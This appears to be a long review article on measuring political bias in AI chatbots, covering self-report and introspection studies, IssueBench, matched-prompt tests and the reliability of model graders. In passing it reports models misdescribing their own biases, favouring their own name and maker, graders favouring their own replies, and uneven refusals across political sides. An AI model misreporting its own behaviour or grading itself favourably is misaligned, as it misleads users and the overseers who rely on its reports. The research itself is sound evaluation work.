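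None of the nine evaluations measured political lean, so these correlations can't be applied to it directly. Demographic bias is probably the closest, and there the direct self-reports had a correlation of −0.11 with the models' behaviour. The flattering shift may carry over to some political questions and not others. It disappeared in the demographic test, where the score could go in either direction and neither was better. "Which way do you lean?" resembles that test. "How often do you treat one side unfairly?" has an obviously flattering answer, so a low number is less trustworthy.

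*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between self-description and behaviour when models give advice. The study turned statements from psychological questionnaires into statements about giving advice, then used realistic dilemmas to test each one. In one dilemma, a five-minute flash sale offers a dream trip to Iceland, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking at once, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

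Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of the raters agreed, since these had no clearly correct answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. However, the midpoint of the self-rating scale does not necessarily correspond to giving impulsive advice half the time, and the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the dilemmas make that option. A stronger result is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others. A mismatch in subject matter is unlikely to explain this, because they matched each dilemma to a particular self-report statement.

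### Self-placement and measured lean

The direct test would be to ask many models to place themselves on a left-right scale and compare each model's answer with its measured lean. No published study appears to have done this, although both measurements are easy to make.

Neuman and colleagues ran their twelve scales on both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam studied. When asked to place itself on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative), the Instruct version answered 4, the midpoint. But it scored −10 on Pew's ideology index, which runs from −10 (most liberal) to +10 (most conservative).

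The Pew score is hard to trust, so it may not show that the model wrongly described itself as a moderate. The base version also scored −10, but placed itself at 5, slightly on the conservative side. On a separate sexism scale, it chose "strongly agree" for every item, which suggests that its answers depended little on the content. The Instruct version's other results were also mixed. On right-wing authoritarianism, it scored 40 on a scale from 8 to 72, again exactly in the middle.

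In the same study, the researchers asked the seven chatbots how much fine-tuning had changed their answers. The estimates averaged 11% in the liberal direction. The measured difference between the two Llama versions was also 11%, but this is probably a coincidence. ChatGPT's estimate was about 40%, while Meta AI, the only one of the seven from Llama's developer, estimated a small change in the opposite direction. The measured figure also depends heavily on the sexism scale, and the average for the other eleven scales is only about 3%.

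### Whether models can introspect

Most self-reports may be generic even if models have some ability to introspect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to be caused by the process it describes. If a model treats both sides equally but says "I am neutral" only because it has learned to recite the phrase, its report is accurate but was not caused by that equal treatment.

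The best-known evidence in favour comes from two sets of experiments. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted patterns into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they detected anything. The results suggested that the models had some ability to detect the patterns, and that more capable models were better at it.

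The same year, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language and found that similarity between models largely explained a model's apparent advantage in reporting on itself. If a similar model can predict a model's answers nearly as well as the model itself can, the prediction doesn't require inside access. In a second paper, Song's group argued that introspection requires access that outsiders lack, not just a causal link between an internal state and a report.

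Atkinson and colleagues designed an experiment in which a model couldn't guess the right self-report from common sense. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters (for example, between washing machines for Gregor Samsa). Each character had random weights for five features, such as noise and price. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

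The model learned to make good choices long before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers never trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but they did not develop accurate descriptions in the main experiment.

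The researchers then looked for signs that the same process produced both the choices and the descriptions. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one model that described itself accurately and one that didn't, and estimated which of the newly trained weights mattered for each task. The overlap between the two sets of weights averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some inaccurate models scored at least as high as some accurate ones, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model is introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues also warn that it may not work for preferences more complicated than five numbers.

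In the early stage of this experiment, the model followed definite preferences that it could not describe, which is a good reason to distrust denials of bias. The later stage shows that accurate descriptions can develop, but political self-reports may be a harder case. Nobody trained Qwen3-32B on what to say about its characters' tastes, so its descriptions had to draw on what it had learned from the choices. Developers do train chatbots on how to talk about their own politics, so a chatbot can give a trained answer that need not depend on its behaviour.

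Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a tendency that appears only across many replies may not be represented in the separate computation that produces each one, which would make it hard for the model to report. The experiment with fictional characters partly contradicts this, since the model learned to report weights that governed many choices. But all five weights affected every choice, whereas a political lean might consist of loaded vocabulary on immigration and refusals on abortion, with nothing in common that a model could report.

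### The name in the system prompt

A model's self-report also depends on which model it identifies as, and that may not be fixed. When researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used this confusion to study whether models favour themselves.

Researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A model favoured its own name if it paired that name with a pleasant word or its rival's name with an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would do this about 50% of the time. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 87 to 98% of the time. When the researchers used GPT-4o through the developer interface, which lacks the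 website's system prompt, the figures fell to 51 and 53%. Adding one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT raised them to between 91 and 94%.

The researchers then gave the models false identities. When the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured the GPT name less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to favouring Claude when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference when told it was ChatGPT. The effect even appeared with an invented model called Kingo. To test whether the models were only role-playing, the researchers also told them to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference did not change.

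The models also preferred the company and chief executive associated with their assigned name. Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Pairing names with words like "love" and "war" is an artificial task, so preferences of over 90% there don't imply equally large distortions in ordinary answers. They are still a reason for caution when a political question involves the model's maker, such as whether to regulate AI companies more strictly, and when developers have a model grade its own political answers. If a user asks a chatbot which of two chatbots is more politically neutral, the answer may depend on the name in its system prompt.

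## Tests that use ordinary requests and matched prompts

If a chatbot's description of its own neutrality is weak evidence, researchers can instead examine the work it does for people. Users ask for explanations and drafts far more often than for opinions, and a draft can favour a side without stating a view. A blog post on rent control might give tenants' arguments four paragraphs and landlords' arguments one sentence. A multiple-choice questionnaire would not detect that imbalance, so researchers and developers increasingly use open-ended tasks.

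Researchers have used ordinary requests to test models for political bias in two main ways. One is to name a subject without suggesting a side and see which side the model's text favours. The other is to use matched prompts, which are two requests on one topic that differ only in the political side they take, and compare how well the model helps with each. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

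### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the largest test that uses ordinary requests, *IssueBench*. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, used GPT-4 to find about 32,000 English ones that concerned politics, and grouped similar messages into 212 issues. Annotators then took the messages that asked for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank, keeping the original spelling. One user's request for a poem about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about" followed by a blank. This produced 3,916 templates.

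Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. In November 2024 the researchers tested eight models, all now superseded, on a subset of the prompts that used 1,000 templates. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal or as only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, or only against the issue.

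Even with the neutral version, every model had a usual stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on the issue received the same label. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, usually writing neutral or ambivalent text on 69 of them and taking a side on the other 111. Some of the sides it took are uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence, but it also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. It almost always stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

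The wording of the issues may explain part of that contrast. "The ethics of abortion" is phrased as a subject for debate, while "the reduction of carbon emissions" and "helping the homeless" are phrased as goals, and a text about a goal usually presents it as worth reaching.

Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican users of iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer policy questions, on 20 issues. They scored each group and model by subtracting the share of users or texts against a policy from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues the models were also more extreme than either group, but this is partly because a single model is being compared with a population. A model that mildly favours a policy in every text scores +1, while a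 group that favours it by 94% to 6% scores only +0.88.

Models that usually took one side of an issue could still argue the other on request. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when told to be positive and mostly negative ones on 197 when told to be negative. But it often added a point for the other side. The more one-sidedly positive its texts on an issue were by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative one when asked to be negative (a correlation of −0.65).

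### The Swedish election of 2026

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method to much newer models before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 107 proposals, mostly from voting advice applications, and translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish. They put three versions of each proposal into every template and sent the prompts to six models between 30 July and 12 August, for a total of 148,302 requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model then used for chat.

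GPT was the most balanced, writing mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals in their neutral version. Grok did this on only nine and wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal, which is strange because the list includes both lower taxes and higher taxes on the rich, and both leaving NATO and spending more on defence.

The likely reason is that the prompts meant to be neutral were slightly slanted. In their own example, the researchers turned the proposal that Sweden should adopt the euro into a request for an essay on *why* it should. A model that follows such a request will support the proposal, whatever it is.

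Two of the proposals help to separate this habit from a political lean. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. They aren't exact opposites, but a progressive would normally support the first and oppose the second. Scores run from −2 (only against) to 2 (only for). Half the difference between the two scores measures the lean, and their average measures the habit of supporting whatever the proposal is:

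| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the Act | Progressive lean | Habit of supporting the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | 1.92 | −1.19 | 0.73 |
| Average of the other five | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The other five models supported both proposals about equally, so on average they showed almost no lean here. Grok also tended to support proposals, but it had a clear conservative lean. It gave more support than the others to banning burqas and niqabs in public (1.36 against 0.54) and to deporting people with dual citizenship (1.55 against 0.68). The wording can't explain these gaps, because every model received the same requests. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's texts with Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his politics.

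The headline's claim of a "middle ground" is less well supported. Bruinsma and colleagues measured each model's distance from each party's official positions. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. But the parties' positions take only the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model that always wrote balanced text would score zero on every question, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, somewhere between 1 and 2. The measured distances run from 1.45 to 1.92. A balanced model would therefore have scored much like these six, and its "closest" party would have been the one with the fewest strong opinions.

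### Anthropic's matched prompts

Matched prompts don't need neutral wording, because each request openly takes a side. Anthropic published one such test, Paired Prompts, in November 2025. It contains 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, a funny story or an argument, and identifying research that backs up a position. One pair matches a request about Democratic healthcare policies with one about Republican healthcare policies.

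Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the grader, scores the replies on three measures. The first is even-handedness, which means that both requests get help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair of replies would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The second is how often replies acknowledge opposing perspectives, for instance with a sentence that begins "However". The third is how often the model refuses.

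| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The gap between them and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because the models ran under different conditions. Claude had the system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

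A high score for opposing perspectives isn't clearly good. If a user wants a persuasive essay for a debating competition, a paragraph of counterarguments makes the essay worse. Röttger's group counts this as a mild distortion of what the user asked for. It is a sign of political bias only if the model adds more counterarguments to one side's essays than to the other's.

The main score also doesn't show which side a model's failures went against. If Sonnet 4.5 failed 6% of the pairs, or about 81, it would score 94% whether the failures were split evenly between the two sides or nearly all went against one. An even split would look like carelessness, while a one-sided result would be a systematic lean.

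Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The company attributes the gain to fairer handling of requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

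The following month, Anthropic announced scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This automated news site also ran 36 matched pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from another company judged the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Those results are consistent with 99%, but they are a weak check, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 would be consistent with a true rate of about 90%. In repeated runs, the site found stronger evidence of asymmetric answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested one pair.

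Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's public test in the spring of 2026 for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, and other companies' models did less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% half a year earlier. Grok 4.3 may be less even-handed than Grok 4, but the change of grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.5 may also have affected the score.

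### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two have a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two are emotionally charged. In the charged liberal question on immigration, the user calls border policy racist and mentions dying children, while in the charged conservative one the user describes an invasion. The model should treat the subject the same way each time, though it may match the user's tone.

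A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias in each reply:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political framing;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

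A model can't do well on both of the first two by always agreeing with users or by always correcting them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias in any model. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, mostly personal opinions, uneven coverage and amplified framing.

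Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect in OpenAI's test, whereas models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments moved much further for a conservative asker than for a progressive one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the model's answer moved, while OpenAI measures how far the answer is from its standard of objectivity. Suppose a model's usual answer is one point left of neutral, and a charged question moves it three points toward the asker's side. A liberal question then leaves it four points from neutral, and a conservative question leaves it two. The liberal questions may also have been more provocative, since nobody can guarantee that two charged questions about the border are equally charged.

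OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and even these don't score zero under its strict rubric. A percentage reduction in the score can therefore obscure how close a model is to the standard. For instance, if the reference answers scored 0.05, a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 would cut the model's score by 30% but close 60% of the gap to the references.

The company's most reassuring figure comes from applying the same method to a sample of ordinary traffic. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. The estimates given earlier put the political share of chatbot conversations at about 0.5% to 3.9%. If those shares also held for ChatGPT's responses, the 0.01% limit would correspond to about 0.3% to 2% of political responses, which is still low but could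 be as many as one in 50.

### Equal help and unequal answers

In a matched pair, the user chooses which side the model argues. A model can write equally good speeches for and against a wealth tax and still recommend the tax to everyone who asks whether it is a good idea. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's test would not rule this out. GPT-5.5 may be an example, since it scored 90% on that test but leaned left when testers asked it open questions.

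In the best-known of those tests, published in June 2026, the Washington Post asked chatbots divisive political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and both kinds 16.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for several other models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both kinds in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, the right-wing platform Gab's model, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

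The Post's system prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old. Few users ask for that, and 30 words leave little room for a second side. An independent replication therefore repeated the test on two of the models and removed the unusual conditions one after another:

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
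|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same prompt | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The replication's last step changes only the set of questions. Some of the Post's questions presented a position as right-wing that most Republicans reject, such as using the military to conquer territory for resources. An answer that argues only against conquest is weak evidence of a left-wing lean. The replication therefore kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

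For GPT-5.5, removing the rest of the system prompt had a larger effect than removing the word limit, even though the rest was only a few instructions about style. One of them told the models not to give "the essay" a title. School essays often argue one side, and further runs suggested that the word "essay" had encouraged the model to do the same, though the differences were within the margin of error. An instruction with no political content may therefore have made the model look more partisan.

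These results are a strong objection to the 80% figure as a description of what users normally see, but they don't explain away the lean. A word limit can explain why an answer gives only one side, but not why that side is nearly always the left. A model with no preference would omit the left's arguments about as often as the right's, whereas the Post's figures leave only about 3% of GPT-5.5's answers with right-leaning arguments alone. The fringe questions must account for some of this imbalance. The replication's data are public, so anyone could measure how much by applying the 30-word limit to the mainstream questions alone.

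Even in the most favourable condition, left-only answers outnumbered right-only ones by about five to one. But this condition had only 95 replies per model, consistent with 19 questions asked five times each, so 15.8% is 15 replies. A single question that always drew a left-only answer would account for a third of them.

The replication then scored the same 95 replies more strictly, using two newer language models as graders. A reply that mentioned both sides could now count as leaning left if it favored the left's arguments or gave the right's no serious consideration. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies leaned left at least somewhat, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Since 81.1% of GPT-5.5's replies included arguments from both sides, at least 53.7% must have done so and still leaned left (81.1 + 72.6 − 100). The Post's method of counting whether both sides appear would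 miss the lean in those replies.

The preferences were mostly mild. On a separate scale for each reply's overall position, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's responses were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 15.8% were slightly left of centre and none were further left. Some of the questions were also loaded. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail, so a defence of academic freedom could count as left-leaning. On other questions, such as those about tariffs, an accurate summary of the evidence may favour one party's current policy. The 72.6% therefore measures how often GPT-5.5's answers preferred the side labelled left, and some of that preference may not be a fault.

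Claude's more balanced answers also fit a report by its developer, Anthropic, that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. A 30-word limit on answers would hide much of that improvement.

### Training the asymmetry away

Phan's group, mostly based at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, tried in May 2026 to remove such asymmetries through training. They were studying what they call covert political bias, which appears in tone, emphasis and selective caveats rather than in openly stated opinions. Their opening example compares GPT-5.5's responses to separate requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. The model gave a long list of harms under ten headings for Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead criticised particular governments, movements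 and interpretations.

Their test contains 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the two sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue both for and against each subject. Anthropic's method instead uses opposing requests on a single topic. Comparing two subjects adds a difficulty, because Obama and Reagan did different things in office and a fair critic might have more to say against one of them.

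Phan and colleagues use two scores. For sentiment consistency, a grader compares the rhetoric of the two replies in a pair, using a list of 38 techniques. For helpfulness consistency, the grader rates each reply separately and averages the results. Despite its name, the second score measures helpfulness, not consistency. A model that fully helps one side and always refuses the other would score 50%, the same as a model that gives both sides half-hearted help.

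The two scores are meant to block two shortcuts. A model could be perfectly symmetrical by hedging on everything, or very helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side asks. The researchers therefore trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on two sets of prompts, about 500 in each. On one set they rewarded helpfulness alone. On the other, the reward was a product:

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

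Suppose balance and helpfulness each range from 0 to 1. A refusal might score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while propaganda might score 0 for balance and 1 for helpfulness. Adding the two scores would give each reply half the maximum. Multiplying them gives each reply zero, so a model has to be both balanced and helpful in the same reply to earn any credit.

The measured improvement was large, with GPT-5.5 as the grader:

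| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |

A small open model overtook much larger ones on all three measures. The result on Anthropic's test is the most convincing, because that test's prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. A sentiment consistency of 61.5% still leaves a lot of asymmetry. If no bias, slight bias and frequent bias score 1, 0.5 and 0, a model with slight bias in 77% of pairs and none in the rest would get 61.5%.

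The training needed only about 1,000 prompts and no human labels. It is less clear whether the model got worse at anything. Phan and colleagues report that the training preserved overall helpfulness, but a high helpfulness score on political requests doesn't show that the model is still as good at mathematics or programming. The reward also penalises hedging, so a developer who wants persuasive essays to include opposing perspectives, as Anthropic's second measure encourages, might see some of the gain in helpfulness as a loss. When the researchers used instructions alone, giving Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness system prompt, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell at about the same rate.

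The method also depends on someone deciding where the middle is. For each topic in the balance training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and replies halfway between them earned the highest reward. If the left-leaning example is two points left of centre and the right-leaning one is six points right, the halfway point is two points right of centre, and the model will learn to treat that as balanced. The researchers checked their examples for this asymmetry and acknowledge that any that remained would pass into the trained model.

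It is also unclear how much the training changes a model's preferences when nobody tells it which side to take. The researchers had the model choose between US policy proposals and compared its choices with the positions of American politicians. They describe its preferences after training as more centrist but within the same range as before. This fits the aim of the training, which was to make the model treat opposing sides more symmetrically, not to change which policies it would pick.

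## Language models as graders of political neutrality

Anthropic's matched-prompt test produces 2,700 replies per model, too many for people to read each time a new version comes out, so a language model scores them. OpenAI's test, IssueBench and the Swedish election study also use language models as graders, so any slant or unreliability in the graders affects the published scores.

A grader is a model prompted with the text under review, a rubric (written instructions on what to look for) and a list of permitted verdicts. *Clash of Languages*, which measured even-handedness as well as neutral points, prints a rubric adapted from Anthropic's. The grader sees two conversations, such as one in which a user wants an editorial defending environmental policies and another in which a user wants one opposing them. It answers A if the tested model was more willing to help the first user, B if the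 second, and C if the model treated them alike. The content of the two replies may differ, but when users ask for arguments, the grader should also compare how much evidence each reply offers and how persuasive it is. A model's score is the share of its conversation pairs that receive a C.

Declining both requests also earns a C, so a model that refused every political request would score 100%. That is a good reason to report refusals separately, as Anthropic does.

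### Letting Claude grade Claude

In Anthropic's published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself, Claude Opus 4.1 and four competitors. An obvious objection is that an AI should not grade itself for political bias, especially when the same company wrote the rubric and trained the model towards the same ideal of fairness. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, leaves the judgement to people instead; Harrison (2025) describes a study in which Hall and two coauthors studied how slanted chatbots' answers seemed to users. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, makes the broader complaint that without better tools, technology executives are left to decide the ideological direction of their models.

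Anthropic responded by repeating the grading with other models. It reports that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on even-handedness for 94% of pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 for 92%. Agreement was 85% in a similar comparison with human graders, and the company concludes that models were substantially more consistent than people.

Opus 4.1 comes from the same developer as Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5 is the more useful check. It graded a subsample of 250 prompts, and Anthropic's appendix describes where it disagreed with Claude. The largest gap was in the grades for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only acknowledged that the issue was complex, or in which both replies helped but one was much better argued. Claude marked those pairs as failing. The thresholds also differed, because the Claude grader used the probability of each verdict, but GPT-5's probabilities were unavailable,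 so only its written verdict counted.

Llama 4's score of 66%, the most striking result in the original test, therefore depends partly on the choice of grader. Claude's verdicts seem closer to the rubric, which requires comparable substance on both sides, but Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined the disagreements itself.

### What 92% agreement is worth

Two graders that pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither can tell a balanced pair from an unbalanced one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

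κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, they will both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

| Share of pairs each grader passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa when observed agreement is 92% |
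|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

These rows are illustrations, since the pass rates in Anthropic's subsample may have differed. The six models' published scores average just under 90%, so the middle row is a reasonable guess.

The comparison with people has the same problem. If the human graders each passed 70% of their pairs, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64, which is higher than the 0.56 in the middle row. Without the pass rates, we can't conclude that the models were more consistent than people just because they agreed 92% of the time and people agreed 85% of the time.

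Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. The even-handedness scores given by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. If this was calculated from one score per model, Llama 4 could account for much of it, because it scored far below the other five models, and one such outlier can produce a high correlation even when the graders rank the rest differently.

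In *Clash of Languages*, Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9% of 2,419 pairs and GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2% of the same pairs, with a kappa of only 0.28. These figures imply that the two models agreed on about 88% of the pairs, compared with the 84% expected by chance. They also imply that Gemini failed about 64 of the roughly 68 pairs that GPT-5.4-mini failed, plus about 277 others. The low kappa therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4-mini's lower standard rather than from random grading.

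The researchers examined 12 of the disputed pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of them, the model being graded had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one, or had written a balanced overview instead of the case the user requested. GPT-5.4-mini counted these replies as help because they contained substantive text. GPT-5 seems to have been lenient towards Llama 4 in much the same way.

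Two of the three graders, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, differed by 11 percentage points on how often models were even-handed, but all three agreed that models' help was most unequal on gender, immigration and climate change. In the main analysis, which used Gemini, this held for all 11 models. A finding that models handle immigration worse than public transport is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

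### Favouring one's own answers

A model used as a grader may favour its own answers or have a political lean. Adding a grader from another company can expose favouritism, but not a lean that both models share.

Models can strongly prefer the name and maker they have been told are their own, as the word-pairing experiments showed. The graders in *Clash of Languages* saw no model names, so any favouritism had to come from a preference for their own style or standards. The researchers tested for it with three graders that had also written some of the replies. For each one, they took the pairs it had written and subtracted the other two graders' average pass rate from its own:

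| Grader | Difference on its own replies, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | +12.90 | 9.9 to 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.23 | −2.0 to 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.45 | −1.4 to 0.0 |

This calculation doesn't fully separate favouritism from leniency. A grader that passes 98% of all pairs will appear to favour itself if the other two pass only 88%. Command A's overall pass rate was no higher than GPT-5.4-mini's 97.2%, while the other two graders averaged 91.6%, so its general leniency could account for at most 5.6 points, which seems too little to explain a 12.9-point difference. But some of the remainder may not be favouritism either, because Gemini was stricter than usual with Command A's replies, which left a lenient grader more room to differ.

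Command A also made the more basic error of applying the refusal scale backwards, so its refusal scores correlated negatively with those of both other graders (−0.35 and −0.49). Researchers who used Command A as their only grader could have published those scores without noticing the reversal.

The researchers chose Gemini as their main grader, and Gemini rated its own replies 99.6% even-handed, the best result of the 11 models. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, because the other two graders in the audit rated its replies slightly higher still. In Anthropic's test, Claude likewise gave Gemini and Grok slightly better scores than itself. Favouritism seems to be a fault of particular graders, and a few hundred pairs are enough to check for it.

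### A lean that every grader shares

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested their own graders and found that a shared lean is harder to detect. Their benchmark takes models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work. Graders score each reply for ten values, five associated with liberals and five with conservatives, and a formula combines the scores into a number from −100 (right) to 100 (left). To guard against bias, they chose graders whose own results differed: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The three agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91.

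The researchers also had the graders score three control answers. The clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1 and the clearly right-leaning one −62.3. The graders agreed most closely on the balanced answer (a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 7.8 and 10.6 for the other two), but they wrongly placed it well to the left of zero, at an average of 15.5.

A political lean in all three graders would explain this, but the scoring formula might too. The ten values include "nuanced pragmatism" and "moral certainty", and the benchmark's ordering suggests that it counts nuance as liberal and certainty as conservative. If so, a balanced answer will score as left-leaning almost by definition. With equal weights, an answer that is fully nuanced, shows no moral certainty and is neutral on the other eight values would score +20. There was also only one control answer, and it may itself have leaned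 slightly left.

Whatever the cause, the misplaced centre changes the benchmark's conclusions. Claude's average of 24.8 is only 9.3 points to the left of the balanced control. Grok's average of −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, is 23.3 points to the right of the control. A fourth grader that agreed with the first three would not show whether it is better to measure from zero or from the control.

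### Checks against people

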